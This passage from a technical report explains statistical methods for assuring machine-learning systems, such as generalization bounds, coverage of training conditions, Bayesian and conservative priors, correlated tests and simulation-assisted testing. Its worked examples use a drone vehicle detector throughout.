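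The limits are still loose. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) gives an example in which the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the certificate adds about 1.8, so the guaranteed limit is about 3.8. A loss of 2 nats means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−2), or 14%, but at 3.8 nats that probability is only about 2%. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) certified a loss of at most 13.6 bits per token for the small language model Gemma-2B, compared with 18.0 for random guessing. A tester could not turn any of these figures into a limit on how often a model gives a wrong or harmful answer.

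The bounds are more practical when the developer adjusts only the prompt, because a prompt has a short description. Fifty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 take about 830 bits to describe. If the prompt caused no errors on its training examples, the developer would need about 11,600 examples to bound its error rate at 5%. A code that uses only 4 bits per token for fluent text would lower that number to about 2,800. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) also uses more informative reference distributions to reduce the number of examples needed.

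### Comparison with a held-out test

Langford compared the two approaches on real data. For decision trees, the Occam bound computed from all the data was sometimes tighter than an ordinary limit computed from a held-out fifth of the data, but only on the smaller data sets. Langford also tested support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, on eight problems with 145 to 1,428 examples. There, a PAC-Bayes bound computed from all the data was clearly looser than a limit computed from a held-out 30%.

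In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) found that PAC-Bayes training-set bounds matched a common approximate test-set bound but were looser than the exact binomial one. They used 30 to 60 examples of a simple artificial problem, and optimised both the learning method and the bound. Training-set bounds should do best when data are so scarce that holding any back for testing harms the model.

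Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, found the opposite. They cut two real data sets to as few as 92 and 75 examples. The held-out limits rose to between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes limits stayed below 20% on one set and 50% on the other. However, they held out only a tenth of the data. Nine test examples cannot give a limit below 31% at their confidence level, even if the model gets all nine right. Holding out 30 of the 92 could have given a limit of 11%, but would have taken a third of the data away from training. They reported similar results when they held out a fifth.

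The drone's developer can set aside 59 of 10,000 vehicles for testing before training, which removes 0.6% of the training data and would hardly affect the detector. The exact binomial limit then applies to the fixed network that the drone will carry. Training-set bounds could help a developer who has a hundred labelled examples and no way to get more. But a buyer with training access would usually gain more by asking for a held-out set before training starts.

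### What the training data leave out

Both kinds of bound assume that the examples are drawn independently from the conditions in which the system will be used. Langford calls this the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. Training sets often violate it, because developers film where it is convenient, add extra examples of rare vehicles and make altered copies of images. For example, a 3% certificate calculated from summer footage would apply only to summer conditions.

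Training access lets the tester look for missing conditions. A detector may have seen plenty of snow and plenty of dusk but never a vehicle in snow at dusk, so the tester should check combinations as well as single conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the set difference combinatorial coverage as

(combinations in use that are missing from training) / (all combinations in use).

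A two-way version counts pairs of conditions. If the drone will meet 40 pairs and the training set lacks six, the difference is 15%.

*Assured Autonomy*, a NIST presentation by Kuhn, describes an experiment with satellite images that may or may not contain an aeroplane. The researchers summarised each image by 12 features with three possible ranges each, which gives 594 possible pairs of ranges from different features. They trained one model on images of Southern California and another on images of Northern California, then tested each on the other region.

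| Training region | Training images | Pairs in the other region missing from training | Did performance drop there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 21,151 | 12% | Yes |
| Northern California | 10,849 | 2% | No |

The northern set was half the size of the southern set but more varied. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the 2022 paper, report that it contained 93% of the possible pairs, against 83% for the southern set. Choosing by coverage rather than size would therefore have picked the right model. However, this comparison involves only one pair of regions, and a random choice would have had a 50% chance of being right.

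The slides also report that accuracy was higher on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training than on images with some combinations missing from training. When researchers retrained a model with a few images from a new region, choosing images that filled gaps in coverage gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random.

Some gaps in the training data matter much more than others. In an experiment on RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft, Lanus and colleagues left selected conditions out of the training data and measured recall, the share of aircraft that the model finds. Omitting a type of terrain or a time of day clearly affected recall (*p* = 0.0007 and 0.0011). Omitting a season had a weaker effect (*p* = 0.04), and they detected no effect from omitting a camera angle (*p* = 0.24). A tester can use the coverage difference to decide where to look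 first, but can't infer a miss rate from it.

The result also depends on which conditions the tester lists and how many they combine. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) cites studies of ordinary software in which interactions among six or fewer inputs caused most failures. The aeroplane data have 594 possible pairs but about 674,000 combinations of six, so a training set can contain every pair and still lack many combinations of six. For images, the tester must also choose features that affect the network's answers. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) addresses this by learning a measure of similarity from the data.

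### Reweighting for a known shift

If the developer's data contain every condition but in the wrong proportions, the tester can reweight them, as with the archive of 60 old tests described earlier. Each example's weight is the share of its condition in use divided by that condition's share in the data. Suppose the developer has held back 10,000 labelled vehicles from the training collection, 95% of them on clear days, 4% at dusk and 1% in snow. If the shares in use are 50%, 30% and 20%, the weights are 0.53, 7.5 and 20.

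The weights remove the bias, but a few snow images now have a large influence on the result. Leslie Kish's approximation for the effective sample size is (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each example. For the drone it gives

10,000 / (0.5²/0.95 + 0.3²/0.04 + 0.2²/0.01) ≈ 1,535.

If the collection had only ten snow images, with more clear-day images to keep the total the same, the effective sample size would be about 235. If it had no snow images, weighting could not correct the estimate.

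As with the archive, a zero-failure claim is affected more. A detector that misses 25% of vehicles in snow and none elsewhere has a 5% miss rate in use, but only 0.25% in the developer's collection. Ruling out such a detector takes 1,197 random examples without a miss from the collection, compared with 59 from the operational profile. Limits calculated from training errors must also be multiplied by the largest weight. The 7% limit for the 1,000-bit detector becomes 139%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

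Reweighting also assumes that the detector misses vehicles equally often in the developer's snow footage and in the snow where the drone will fly. That may be wrong if the footage shows light snow on a runway and the drone will fly over forests in midwinter.

### Assuring the procedure that retrains the model

A developer might retrain the detector every month as new footage arrives. The buyer would then want to approve the learning procedure once, instead of testing every version. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that a claim about the procedure is much harder to support than a claim about one trained model. A model's failure probability depends on its training set, and the procedure's failure probability is the average over all the training sets it might receive.

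Their main result applies to any tester who can run the procedure as often as they like but doesn't analyse its code. Suppose a rare kind of image turns up in 5% of training sets and makes the resulting detector useless. The procedure's average miss rate is then at least 5%, so a test with 95% confidence must pass it at most 5% of the time. But a tester with only enough data for one training set has a 95% chance of having none of these images, in which case the results would look the same as those of a perfect procedure. The test can therefore pass a perfect procedure at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the time.

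A perfect learning procedure's chance of passing rises slowly with more data. With enough data for ten training sets, it can pass at most 8.4% of the time, and it can pass every time only with enough for about 59. Luo and Barber show that a simple test comes close to this limit. The tester splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each, and tests each model on one extra example. If a training set has 10,000 vehicles, 59 batches take about 590,000. Cross-validation, which reuses the same data in many different splits, can't do much better.

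A learning procedure is stable if removing one training example changes the model's performance little. Luo and Barber also find that knowing a procedure is stable helps only if the stability is so strong that different training sets produce models with almost the same failure rate. Testing one model is then enough to assess the procedure. Moderate stability leaves the limit unchanged. Theoretical analysis can go further for simple procedures such as nearest neighbours, but Luo and Barber think modern procedures are often too complex for it.

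A procedure that produces acceptable detectors on average could still produce a bad one this month. Testing all twelve monthly versions would take 708 tests a year, far fewer than 590,000 labelled examples. The buyer could reduce the 708 tests by measuring how often each new version disagrees with the last one it tested.

### When training access adds tests

Suppose the training set contains no vehicles in snow at dusk, and these make up 8% of the vehicles the drone will meet. The 59-test plan still supports the overall 5% claim, but about five of the tests will involve such vehicles. A detector that misses 25% of them and no others has an overall miss rate of 2%, so it passes the plan 30% of the time.

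Without seeing the training data, a buyer might have accepted that risk unknowingly. A buyer who sees the gap may want a separate claim for snow at dusk. Eleven tests there without a miss would rule out a 25% miss rate, and 59 would rule out a 5% miss rate, the limit used elsewhere. The total would rise from 59 tests to 70 for the 25% limit or 118 for the 5% limit. A buyer with access to the training data can also reject tests the developer has already run if their images appear in the training set.

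The buyer has alternatives to more testing. For a model trained in the desert but needed in the Arctic, Lanus and colleagues suggest choosing another model with better coverage, alerting a person when the system encounters conditions missing from its training data, or collecting images of those conditions and retraining. If the buyer retrained the drone's detector, the test count would restart at zero. The buyer could avoid the extra tests by not flying the drone in snow at dusk, but would then have to draw the original 59 tests from the remaining conditions.

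## Counting earlier evidence with Bayesian priors

Suppose the detector found all 30 vehicles in an earlier trial. The 59-test plan does not count this result. A Bayesian analysis can, because it starts from a **prior**, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes about the failure probability before the new tests. The prior can also include evidence from simulations and prototypes, although this evidence should usually count for less.

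### The beta-binomial update

Testers usually choose a beta distribution as the prior. A beta(*a*, *b*) prior on the failure probability *p* has a density proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1). The chance of *k* misses in *n* independent tests is proportional to *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two, so it is a beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*) distribution. The tester therefore adds the new misses to *a* and the new successes to *b*.

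When *a* is 1, the probability that the failure rate exceeds *x* is (1 − *x*)^*b*. After *n* tests without a miss, it is (1 − *x*)^(*b*+*n*). For a 95% probability that the drone's detector misses at most 5% of vehicles, *b* + *n* must be at least 59, the same number the zero-failure formula gives.

| Prior | What it counts | New tests without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | No earlier tests; every failure rate is equally likely | 58 |
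| beta(1, 16) | 30 earlier successes at half weight | 43 |
| beta(1, 31) | 30 earlier successes at full weight | 28 |

Earlier evidence can also raise the number of tests. If the detector had missed one of the 30 vehicles, the prior would be beta(2, 30) and the tester would need 62 new tests without a miss, four more than with no earlier trial. Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, found the same pattern for accident rates. Earlier experience at half the permitted accident rate reduced the testing needed if the tester trusted that experience enough. At nine-tenths of the permitted rate, only strong trust reduced the testing, and moderate trust increased it. Experience at the permitted rate always increased it.

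For the drone project, Freeman and Wach suggest setting the prior by choosing a best guess of the miss rate and a weight for that guess, measured in tests. A guess of 2% with a weight of 50 gives beta(1, 49), which leaves ten tests to run. Doubling the weight to 100 gives beta(2, 98), which puts the probability that the detector is acceptable at 96%, so the tester would need no tests. A buyer should therefore check the weight as carefully as the guess.

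### Posterior probability and confidence

The 28-test plan gives a 95% posterior probability (the probability after the tests) that the detector is within the limit, which is different from 95% confidence. If a workshop made 1,000 detectors whose miss rates varied exactly as the beta(1, 31) prior describes, about 204 would exceed the 5% limit. About 525 of the 1,000 would pass 28 tests, and about 25 of those, or 5%, would exceed the limit. The posterior probability is the share of the passing detectors that are within the limit.

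A detector that misses 5% of vehicles has a 24% chance of passing 28 tests, so the plan's confidence level is only 76%.

If the prior is right, the posterior probability is more useful to a buyer, who mostly wants to know about the detector that passed. But if the workshop made only detectors with a 6% miss rate, 18% of them would pass 28 tests and 2.6% would pass 59. The tester would report a 95% probability that each detector that passed was within the limit, when none of them were. A regulator who accepts a posterior probability in place of a confidence level gives up a limit on wrong approvals that doesn't depend on the prior.

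A regulator cannot keep that limit and also benefit from the prior, because the limit still takes all 59 tests.

Medical regulators have to make the same choice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) long before it published similar draft advice for drugs. A summary of the draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), says companies must specify and justify the prior before the trial and address how it affects the results and the trial's operating characteristics, which describe how likely the trial is to support correct conclusions. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) notes that companies can calibrate Bayesian designs to traditional error rates. A drone tester who followed this advice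 would report the 24% alongside the 95%.

### Discounting evidence from another system or setting

Thirty earlier successes should get less than full weight if they came from a better camera or a milder season. A power prior reduces their weight by raising their likelihood to a power *w* between 0 and 1. The likelihood of thirty successes is (1 − *p*)^30, so a power of 0.5 gives (1 − *p*)^15, the likelihood of 15 successes. With a weight of *w*, the drone needs 58 − 30*w* new tests, rounded up. The tester should choose *w* before seeing the new results, because otherwise they could easily pick a value that makes the detector pass.

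A mixture prior discounts the old data more when the new results disagree with them, whereas a fixed power discounts them by the same amount whatever the new results are. Suppose the tester thinks the old trial is equally likely to be fully relevant or worthless, and so gives half the weight to beta(1, 31) and half to the uniform prior. Each new set of results shifts weight towards the component under which those results were more probable. After 32 tests without a miss, beta(1, 31) has 94% of the weight, and the posterior probability of an acceptable detector reaches 95%. If there had been five misses in those 32 tests, the weight of beta(1, 31) would have fallen to 34%.

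The uniform component gives a 95% chance that the miss rate exceeds 5%, but most of that chance falls on terrible detectors, which a few tests rule out. If the tester replaces this sceptical half of the mixture with a fixed miss rate of 8%, they need 52 tests. The number of tests therefore depends heavily on which miss rates the sceptical half covers, even when its share of the mixture stays the same.

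A tester can check a prior by calculating how surprising the new results would be if the prior were right. Under beta(1, 31), there is a 53% chance of no misses in 28 tests and only a 4.5% chance of four or more. Four misses would therefore cast doubt on the old trial's relevance as well as on the detector. This check can't expose an overoptimistic prior when the detector passes, because such a prior makes a run without misses likely. To detect that overoptimism, the buyer needs a record of the team's earlier predictions. If a team gave each of its last 20 detectors a 90% chance of being within the limit, and field data later showed that half were, its next 90% estimate deserves little weight.

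### Using the worst prior that fits the evidence

A tester may have good reason to say that a detector probably meets its design goal, but rarely has enough evidence to specify a complete probability distribution for the miss rate. The beta(1, 31) prior also implies an exact probability that the miss rate is between 2.1% and 2.2%. When tests produce few or no failures, such unsupported details can determine the result.

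Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds which of the priors consistent with those beliefs gives the lowest posterior probability that the system is acceptable.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a theorem for an assessor who states one main belief, that the failure probability is at most ε with probability θ. The value ε is the developers' goal, which is stricter than the buyer's limit *p*. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the system is within the limit is at least

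θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The worst prior has just two possible failure rates. It puts the probability θ on ε exactly, since a better system would gain more credit from a run of successes. It puts the rest just above *p*, because a system that barely exceeds the limit is the unacceptable one most likely to pass. To reach a required probability *C*, the tester needs

*n* ≥ [ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / ln((1 − ε)/(1 − *p*)).

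For the drone, *p* is 5% and *C* is 95%. If the developers' goal is a 1% miss rate, the number of tests depends on how strongly the assessor believes they have met it.

| Prior belief that the miss rate is at most 1% | Tests without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72 |
| 70% | 51 |
| 80% | 38 |
| 90% | 19 |

An assessor who is less than about 63% sure that the detector meets the goal needs more than the original 59 tests. The goal must also be well below the limit for the prior belief to reduce the number of tests. An assessor who is 90% sure that the detector misses at most 4% still needs 72 tests, because the tests must then distinguish a 4% miss rate from a 5% one.

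Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to autonomous cars, which by the RAND report's calculation must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Suppose a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% sure that it has succeeded needs only 69 million miles to support the same claim, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. The theorem and the RAND calculation give about the same number when the assessor is roughly 50% sure. A prior belief that the death rate is no higher than ε, here the company's target, can't support a claim that the rate is lower than ε, however many miles the cars drive.

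A single failure increases the amount of testing required much more under the conservative method. After a failure, the worst prior gives a system that met its goal the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, since such a system would hardly ever have failed. Zhao and colleagues consider a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and the conservative method with a 90% belief requires 3.88 billion. For the drone, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1% and certain that it is at least 0.1%. One miss raises the number of tests from 19 to 94, compared with 93 in the ordinary plan that allows one miss.

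### New versions and new places

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a system that has changed or moved. The assessor states the probability that the new version fails no more often than the old one. For example, a developer might retrain the detector after it has passed 19 tests under the 90% belief.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | New tests for the drone | New miles for the cars, after 69 million on the old version |
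|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 6 | 19 million |
| 80% | 50 | 170 million |

With 80% belief, the new detector needs more than the 19 tests that were enough for the old one. The assessor had strong grounds for thinking the old detector met its 1% goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse. If the assessor has equally strong grounds for thinking directly that the new detector meets the goal, the assessor should state that belief and run 19 tests.

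A very long record of success for the old version can even increase the number of tests the new one needs. As the successes accumulate, the best explanation becomes that the old version was far better than expected. Under the worst-case prior, this is most likely in the cases where the new version is worse than the old, so the long record makes those cases more probable.

### Predicting future use

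The drone's commander may care more about the next convoy than about the long-run miss rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that a system will handle its next *m* demands without a failure, given any number of past successes and failures. The assessor can divide the possible failure rates into as many intervals as the evidence supports and give a probability for each. The prior that yields the lowest result puts each interval's probability at a single point, usually one of its ends. Under their formula for failure-free tests, an assessor who starts with the 90% belief and sees 19 successes can claim at least an 89% chance that the drone will find all of the next ten vehicles.

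The worst prior for this claim assumes that a bad detector misses about 5.3% of vehicles, rather than just over 5%. Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the worst for every question. An assessor who reuses one question's worst prior for another will get an overly optimistic answer.

Salako and Muhammad also measure how much a uniform prior can lower the number of tests required. With this prior, a system needs 4,602 demands without a failure to have a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals and use the worst prior consistent with them. The number rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they draw the boundaries. After one failure, it is 9,229 with the uniform prior and between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative ones. Most of the apparent reduction in testing therefore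 came from the shape of the uniform prior within the intervals, and an assessor would rarely have evidence for that shape.

The conservative answer can also be useless. If the assessor has divided the failure rates into only two intervals and the system fails once, the guaranteed probability is zero no matter how many successes follow. This is because the assessor's beliefs still allow good systems to be perfect and bad systems to be almost certain to fail, and the failure shows that this system isn't perfect. Salako and Muhammad reply that the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs allow. Better evidence, such as grounds for a third interval, would remedy the problem.

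### When more successes lower the confidence

These calculations assume independent tests, which an assessor may doubt. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include that doubt in the prior. They use a model with two unknowns, the failure probability *x* and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The tests are independent if λ equals *x*, and failures cluster if λ is larger. The chance of *n* successes in a row is

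(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]^(*n*−1).

If λ is 1, the chance of passing *n* tests is 1 − *x* for any *n*. A detector that misses 5% of vehicles would then have a 95% chance of passing a million tests. This could happen if every test scene were equally easy, or if the people labelling the scenes overlooked the same kind of miss each time.

Suppose the drone's assessor is 90% sure that the detector's miss rate is at most 1%, and thinks there is a 2% chance that its results cluster. The worst prior consistent with these beliefs assigns that 2% to the case where the miss rate is just over 1% and the results are perfectly correlated. Salako and Zhao's method then gives a lower bound on the probability that the miss rate is at most 1%. As the number of successes grows, this bound first rises and then falls.

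| Tests without a miss | Lowest probability that the detector is within the limit |
|---|---|
| 19 | 93.8% |
| 33 | 95.0% |
| 55 | 95.6% |
| 100 | 94.4% |
| 300 | 70% |
| 500 | 24% |

Even a detector with a 1% miss rate has only a 0.7% chance of passing 500 independent tests, while a bad detector with perfectly correlated results has a 95% chance of passing all 500. As successes accumulate, correlation becomes the more likely explanation. If the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that results are correlated, the guaranteed probability peaks at about 92% and never reaches 95%.

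The table shows the lowest probability that the stated beliefs allow, so it does not mean that a sensible person should trust the detector less after 500 successes. Those beliefs include nothing about miss rates well below 1%. If the assessor could also justify a 50% chance that the detector has a miss rate of at most 0.1%, this lowest probability would be 94% after 500 successes. The assessor should therefore collect better evidence about the detector or the independence of the tests before adding hundreds more tests of the same kind.

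Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall when the assessor has a complete prior for the failure probability but doubts that the tests are independent. At first, the result hardly differed from one that assumed independence, and it stayed close for longer when the assessor began with more confidence in the system. After enough successful tests, the two results diverged completely.

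Assuming independence does little harm in some other cases too:

- Doubt about negative correlation, where a failure makes another less likely, has almost no effect when no test fails.
- If the system might be perfect, more successes never lower the guaranteed probability, because a perfect system would also pass every test.
- A few failures among many successes rule out perfect correlation. If the assessor's doubts about independence are weak enough, the guaranteed probability can then approach 100% as successes accumulate, though this may take a great many tests.

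A simple shutdown system for a nuclear reactor might contain no faults, but any vehicle detector will sometimes miss a vehicle. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor aims for one failure in 100,000 and is sure the tests are independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.005%. If the assessor instead starts with a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to 10%. The drone's tester therefore has good reason to spread the tests across sites and have a second person check the labels.

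### The dispute over priors

The obvious objection to all these methods is that the prior supplies confidence that should come from tests. In the drone's 19-test plan, a 95% probability that the detector is acceptable corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The 90% prior belief already gives odds of 9 to 1, so the 19 successes only have to slightly more than double those odds. A detector with a 5% miss rate would pass this plan 38% of the time. If the developer supplies the prior, a buyer may be paying for tests that mostly confirm the developer's opinion.

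Zhao and colleagues say the prior belief must rest on a record, such as the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved sound after long use. Such a record may exist for simple safety software. Building one for neural networks would take many tests, since showing with 95% confidence that a single earlier detector misses at most 1% of vehicles takes 299 tests without a miss. Field data could supply the record with less testing, if someone recorded the misses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's prior could instead rest on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but a vehicle detector has no obvious equivalent.

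Another reply is that ignoring earlier evidence has a drawback too, because it makes a developer with an excellent record run as many tests as a newcomer. Morton and colleagues add that classical statisticians also make prior assumptions, but less openly. This is true of assumptions such as independence, but the 59-test guarantee does not depend on any belief about how good the detector is.

The conservative method addresses part of the objection, because it removes the assumptions that assessors add for mathematical convenience and requires more testing when the stated belief is weak. However, it can't correct an unjustified 90% belief. Salako and Muhammad concede that the stated beliefs will strongly influence the result for extremely reliable systems, and that researchers still need to identify when such beliefs are justified.

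A buyer can limit the damage from a bad prior by setting a minimum number of tests. If the buyer requires at least 45 tests with no misses, a detector with a 5% miss rate would pass less than 10% of the time, however confident its developer was. The best possible prior would then reduce the number of tests from 59 to 45.

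## Using simulations, prototypes and design documents

The power prior discounts earlier successes by a single weight. A tester who knows how results on a cheap version of the drone relate to results on the real one can be more precise. If the real drone nearly always finds the vehicles that the cheap one finds, cheap flights could replace some expensive ones. The tester must first make some flights to learn how often this happens.

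### From a cheap drone to the fielded one

Freeman and Wach link simulation, prototype and fielded system in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows carry conditional probabilities. Each test has one of four outcomes: a vehicle found, a vehicle missed, a false alarm, or an empty scene correctly reported as empty. To get the probability of an outcome on the fielded system, they multiply the probability of each prototype outcome by the probability of the fielded outcome given that prototype outcome, then add the four products. They calculate the prototype's probabilities from the simulation's in the same way. Multiplying the probability of each fielded outcome by its cost and adding the results gives the expected cost of using the system.

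For scenes that contain a vehicle, only two outcomes matter. Let *c* be the cheap drone's miss rate, *a* the fielded drone's miss rate on vehicles the cheap drone missed, and *b* its miss rate on vehicles the cheap drone found. The fielded drone's overall miss rate is then

*p* = *ac* + *b*(1 − *c*).

If *c* is 10%, *a* is 40% and *b* is 1%, the fielded drone misses 4.9% of vehicles, which is just within the limit. A small underestimate of any of the three inputs would mean the drone exceeds the limit.

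| Input | Assumed value | True value | True miss rate of the fielded drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*, the cheap drone's miss rate | 10% | 12% | 5.7% |
| *a*, after a miss by the cheap drone | 40% | 50% | 5.9% |
| *b*, after a success by the cheap drone | 1% | 2% | 5.8% |

An error of one percentage point in *b* matters almost as much as an error of ten points in *a*, because the cheap drone finds nine vehicles in ten. Measuring *b* also takes many tests. Showing with 95% confidence that it is at most 1% takes 299 vehicles that both drones find. Each of those is also a test of the fielded drone, which would have passed the 59-test plan long before. The network therefore saves field tests only if the conditional probabilities come from another source or the tester can use them many times.

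The project's drone trial produced the kind of data needed for these estimates. Wach and colleagues filmed traffic on one street with two drones at once and ran the same detector on both videos. The Ryze Tello, with a 5-megapixel camera, represented an early prototype, and the 21-megapixel Parrot ANAFI represented an early production model. Because both drones filmed the same vehicles, the tester could count how often the detector found a vehicle in one video but missed it in the other.

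Neither article gives a measured conditional probability or a number of tests saved. The trial covered only one street, so even a long stream of traffic would provide little evidence about snow or forest. There was no data for the last link, from the better drone to the fielded one, because the weapons system in the project's scenario is hypothetical.

Under the project's systems theory, two systems with equivalent parts and connections must behave equivalently, but two systems that behave alike may differ inside. Matching results from two drones on one street therefore don't show that the drones will behave alike elsewhere. Evidence that they have the same camera, processor and software is a better reason to expect this, though the theory doesn't provide a way to calculate *b* from that evidence.

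Another study in the programme, described by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, simulated a lens and a camera in front of the detector YOLOv5. It damaged pixels, dimmed the image and changed the resolution to represent manufacturing faults, wear and new parts. These changes altered the detector's performance, so a test result on clean images may not apply to a drone with a worn lens. The researchers still had to calibrate their simulation against a real camera.

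### Choosing the next test by its cost

A tester with several simulators has to decide which one to run next. The Purdue team's method measures uncertainty about each requirement by its entropy,

*H* = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability that the system meets the requirement. Entropy is 1 bit when *P* is 50% and zero when the tester is certain. The method weighs how much each possible test should reduce the entropy against what the test costs, then updates *P* by Bayes' theorem after the result.

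Suppose the tester is 80% sure that the detector works in rain, an entropy of 0.72 bits. A crude simulation costs 1 unit and is right 80% of the time. A realistic one costs 10 units and is right 95% of the time. On average, the crude simulation removes 0.18 bits of uncertainty and the realistic one 0.49, so the crude one removes over three times as much per unit of cost. If the crude simulation is right only 60% of the time, it removes just 0.02 bits, and the realistic one is the better choice. Choosing between them therefore requires knowing how often each is right, which is the same difficulty as with the drones.

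Repeated simulations can also share an error. If the crude simulation's errors were independent from run to run, four passes would raise the tester's belief from 80% to 99.9%. But if the simulation always draws rain too lightly, four passes give no more evidence than one, and the belief should rise only to 94%.

Seif and colleagues tried the method on YOLOv8 in a simulated car driving through a roundabout. The requirements included working in rain, in overhead sunlight and with a quarter of the view blocked. In their slides, they report 41% lower cost when testing stops at an entropy below 0.01, but do not give a baseline beside that figure. The programme's report, from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, gives baselines for a looser stopping threshold of 0.1.

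| Way of choosing tests | Tests needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue method | 17 | 1.61 |
| Random selection | 12 | 3.07 |
| Most realistic simulation only | 10 | 4.34 |

The method took an estimated 48% less computing effort than random selection and 63% less than using only the most realistic simulation, but it needed more tests than either. The estimates are based on the number of pixels, the weather effects and the blocked views. Every test was a simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would replace any drone flights.

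Low entropy also differs in meaning from 95% confidence because it describes the tester's belief. It therefore depends on the prior, and it is just as low when the tester is sure that the system fails as when the tester is sure that it works. One of the listed requirements was an average confidence score above 80%, which a detector could meet while missing many vehicles.

*Synthesis of Different Autonomous Vehicles Test Approaches* (Huang, Arief and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that also covers road tests. The method ranks sources of evidence, with road driving at the top, followed by track tests with virtual traffic, pure simulation, and results from older versions of the software. It fits a statistical surface to the cheapest source, then fits further surfaces to the differences between each source and the next. If simulation predicts that a car will keep a gap of 4 metres,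 but the gap in track tests at similar speeds was 1 metre shorter than simulated, the model predicts about 3 metres. The method then chooses the test expected to give the most information per unit of cost. It works best for a quantity that changes smoothly, such as a gap, and less well for a detector's hits and misses, which can change abruptly from one scene to the next.

Much of the later work on mixing simulators looks for failures rather than estimating how often they occur. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) searches for cases that break a controller's safety requirements. *SimFusion* (2026) uses a classifier to predict when a driving simulator that needs little computation will agree with a realistic one, and runs the realistic one where it matters. A developer could use such methods to find weaknesses quickly, but,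 as with any debug testing, the share of tests that fail is not the system's failure rate.

Testers can also use simulation to decide which field tests to skip, at some risk. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an experiment with small model cars, researchers skipped physical tests when the driving network succeeded in simulation and was fairly certain of its outputs. This removed 44 of 86 tests. For one network, 37 set-ups succeeded in simulation, but 16 of them failed on the real car. High uncertainty flagged most of those 16, but two of the 19 tests skipped for this network would have failed. A drone tester who counted skipped tests as passes could therefore accept a detector well outside a 5% limit.

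### Running the same scenes in simulation and in the field

Paired testing measures the gap between simulation and reality instead of assuming it. The tester draws a long list of scenes from the operational profile, simulates them all, and picks some at random to film in the field. The tester then uses the difference between the paired results to correct the simulated miss rate, as in prediction-powered inference, with the simulator as the predictor. The random choice matters because a correction measured only in easy scenes wouldn't apply to hard ones.

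The saving depends on the correlation ρ between simulated and real results. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that, with *n* pairs and *k* further simulated scenes, the variance of the estimate is that of *n* ordinary field tests multiplied by

1 − ρ²*k*/(*k* + *n*).

Measuring the drone's miss rate to within 2 percentage points takes 457 ordinary field tests. The formula for the equivalent number of pairs gives the following.

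| Correlation between simulation and field | Field tests with 500 further simulations | Field tests with 10,000 further simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 435 | 418 |
| 0.5 | 393 | 347 |
| 0.7 | 321 | 238 |

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) needed 20% to 25% fewer physical trials of robot arms, about the saving the table gives for a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 further simulations. In one case they report, the simulator was too unlike reality to help. Luo and colleagues report that pairing also made real tests markedly more efficient for automated driving and a four-legged robot. Simulation might save less for a good detector than for the robot arms, because correlations tend to be low when failures are rare.

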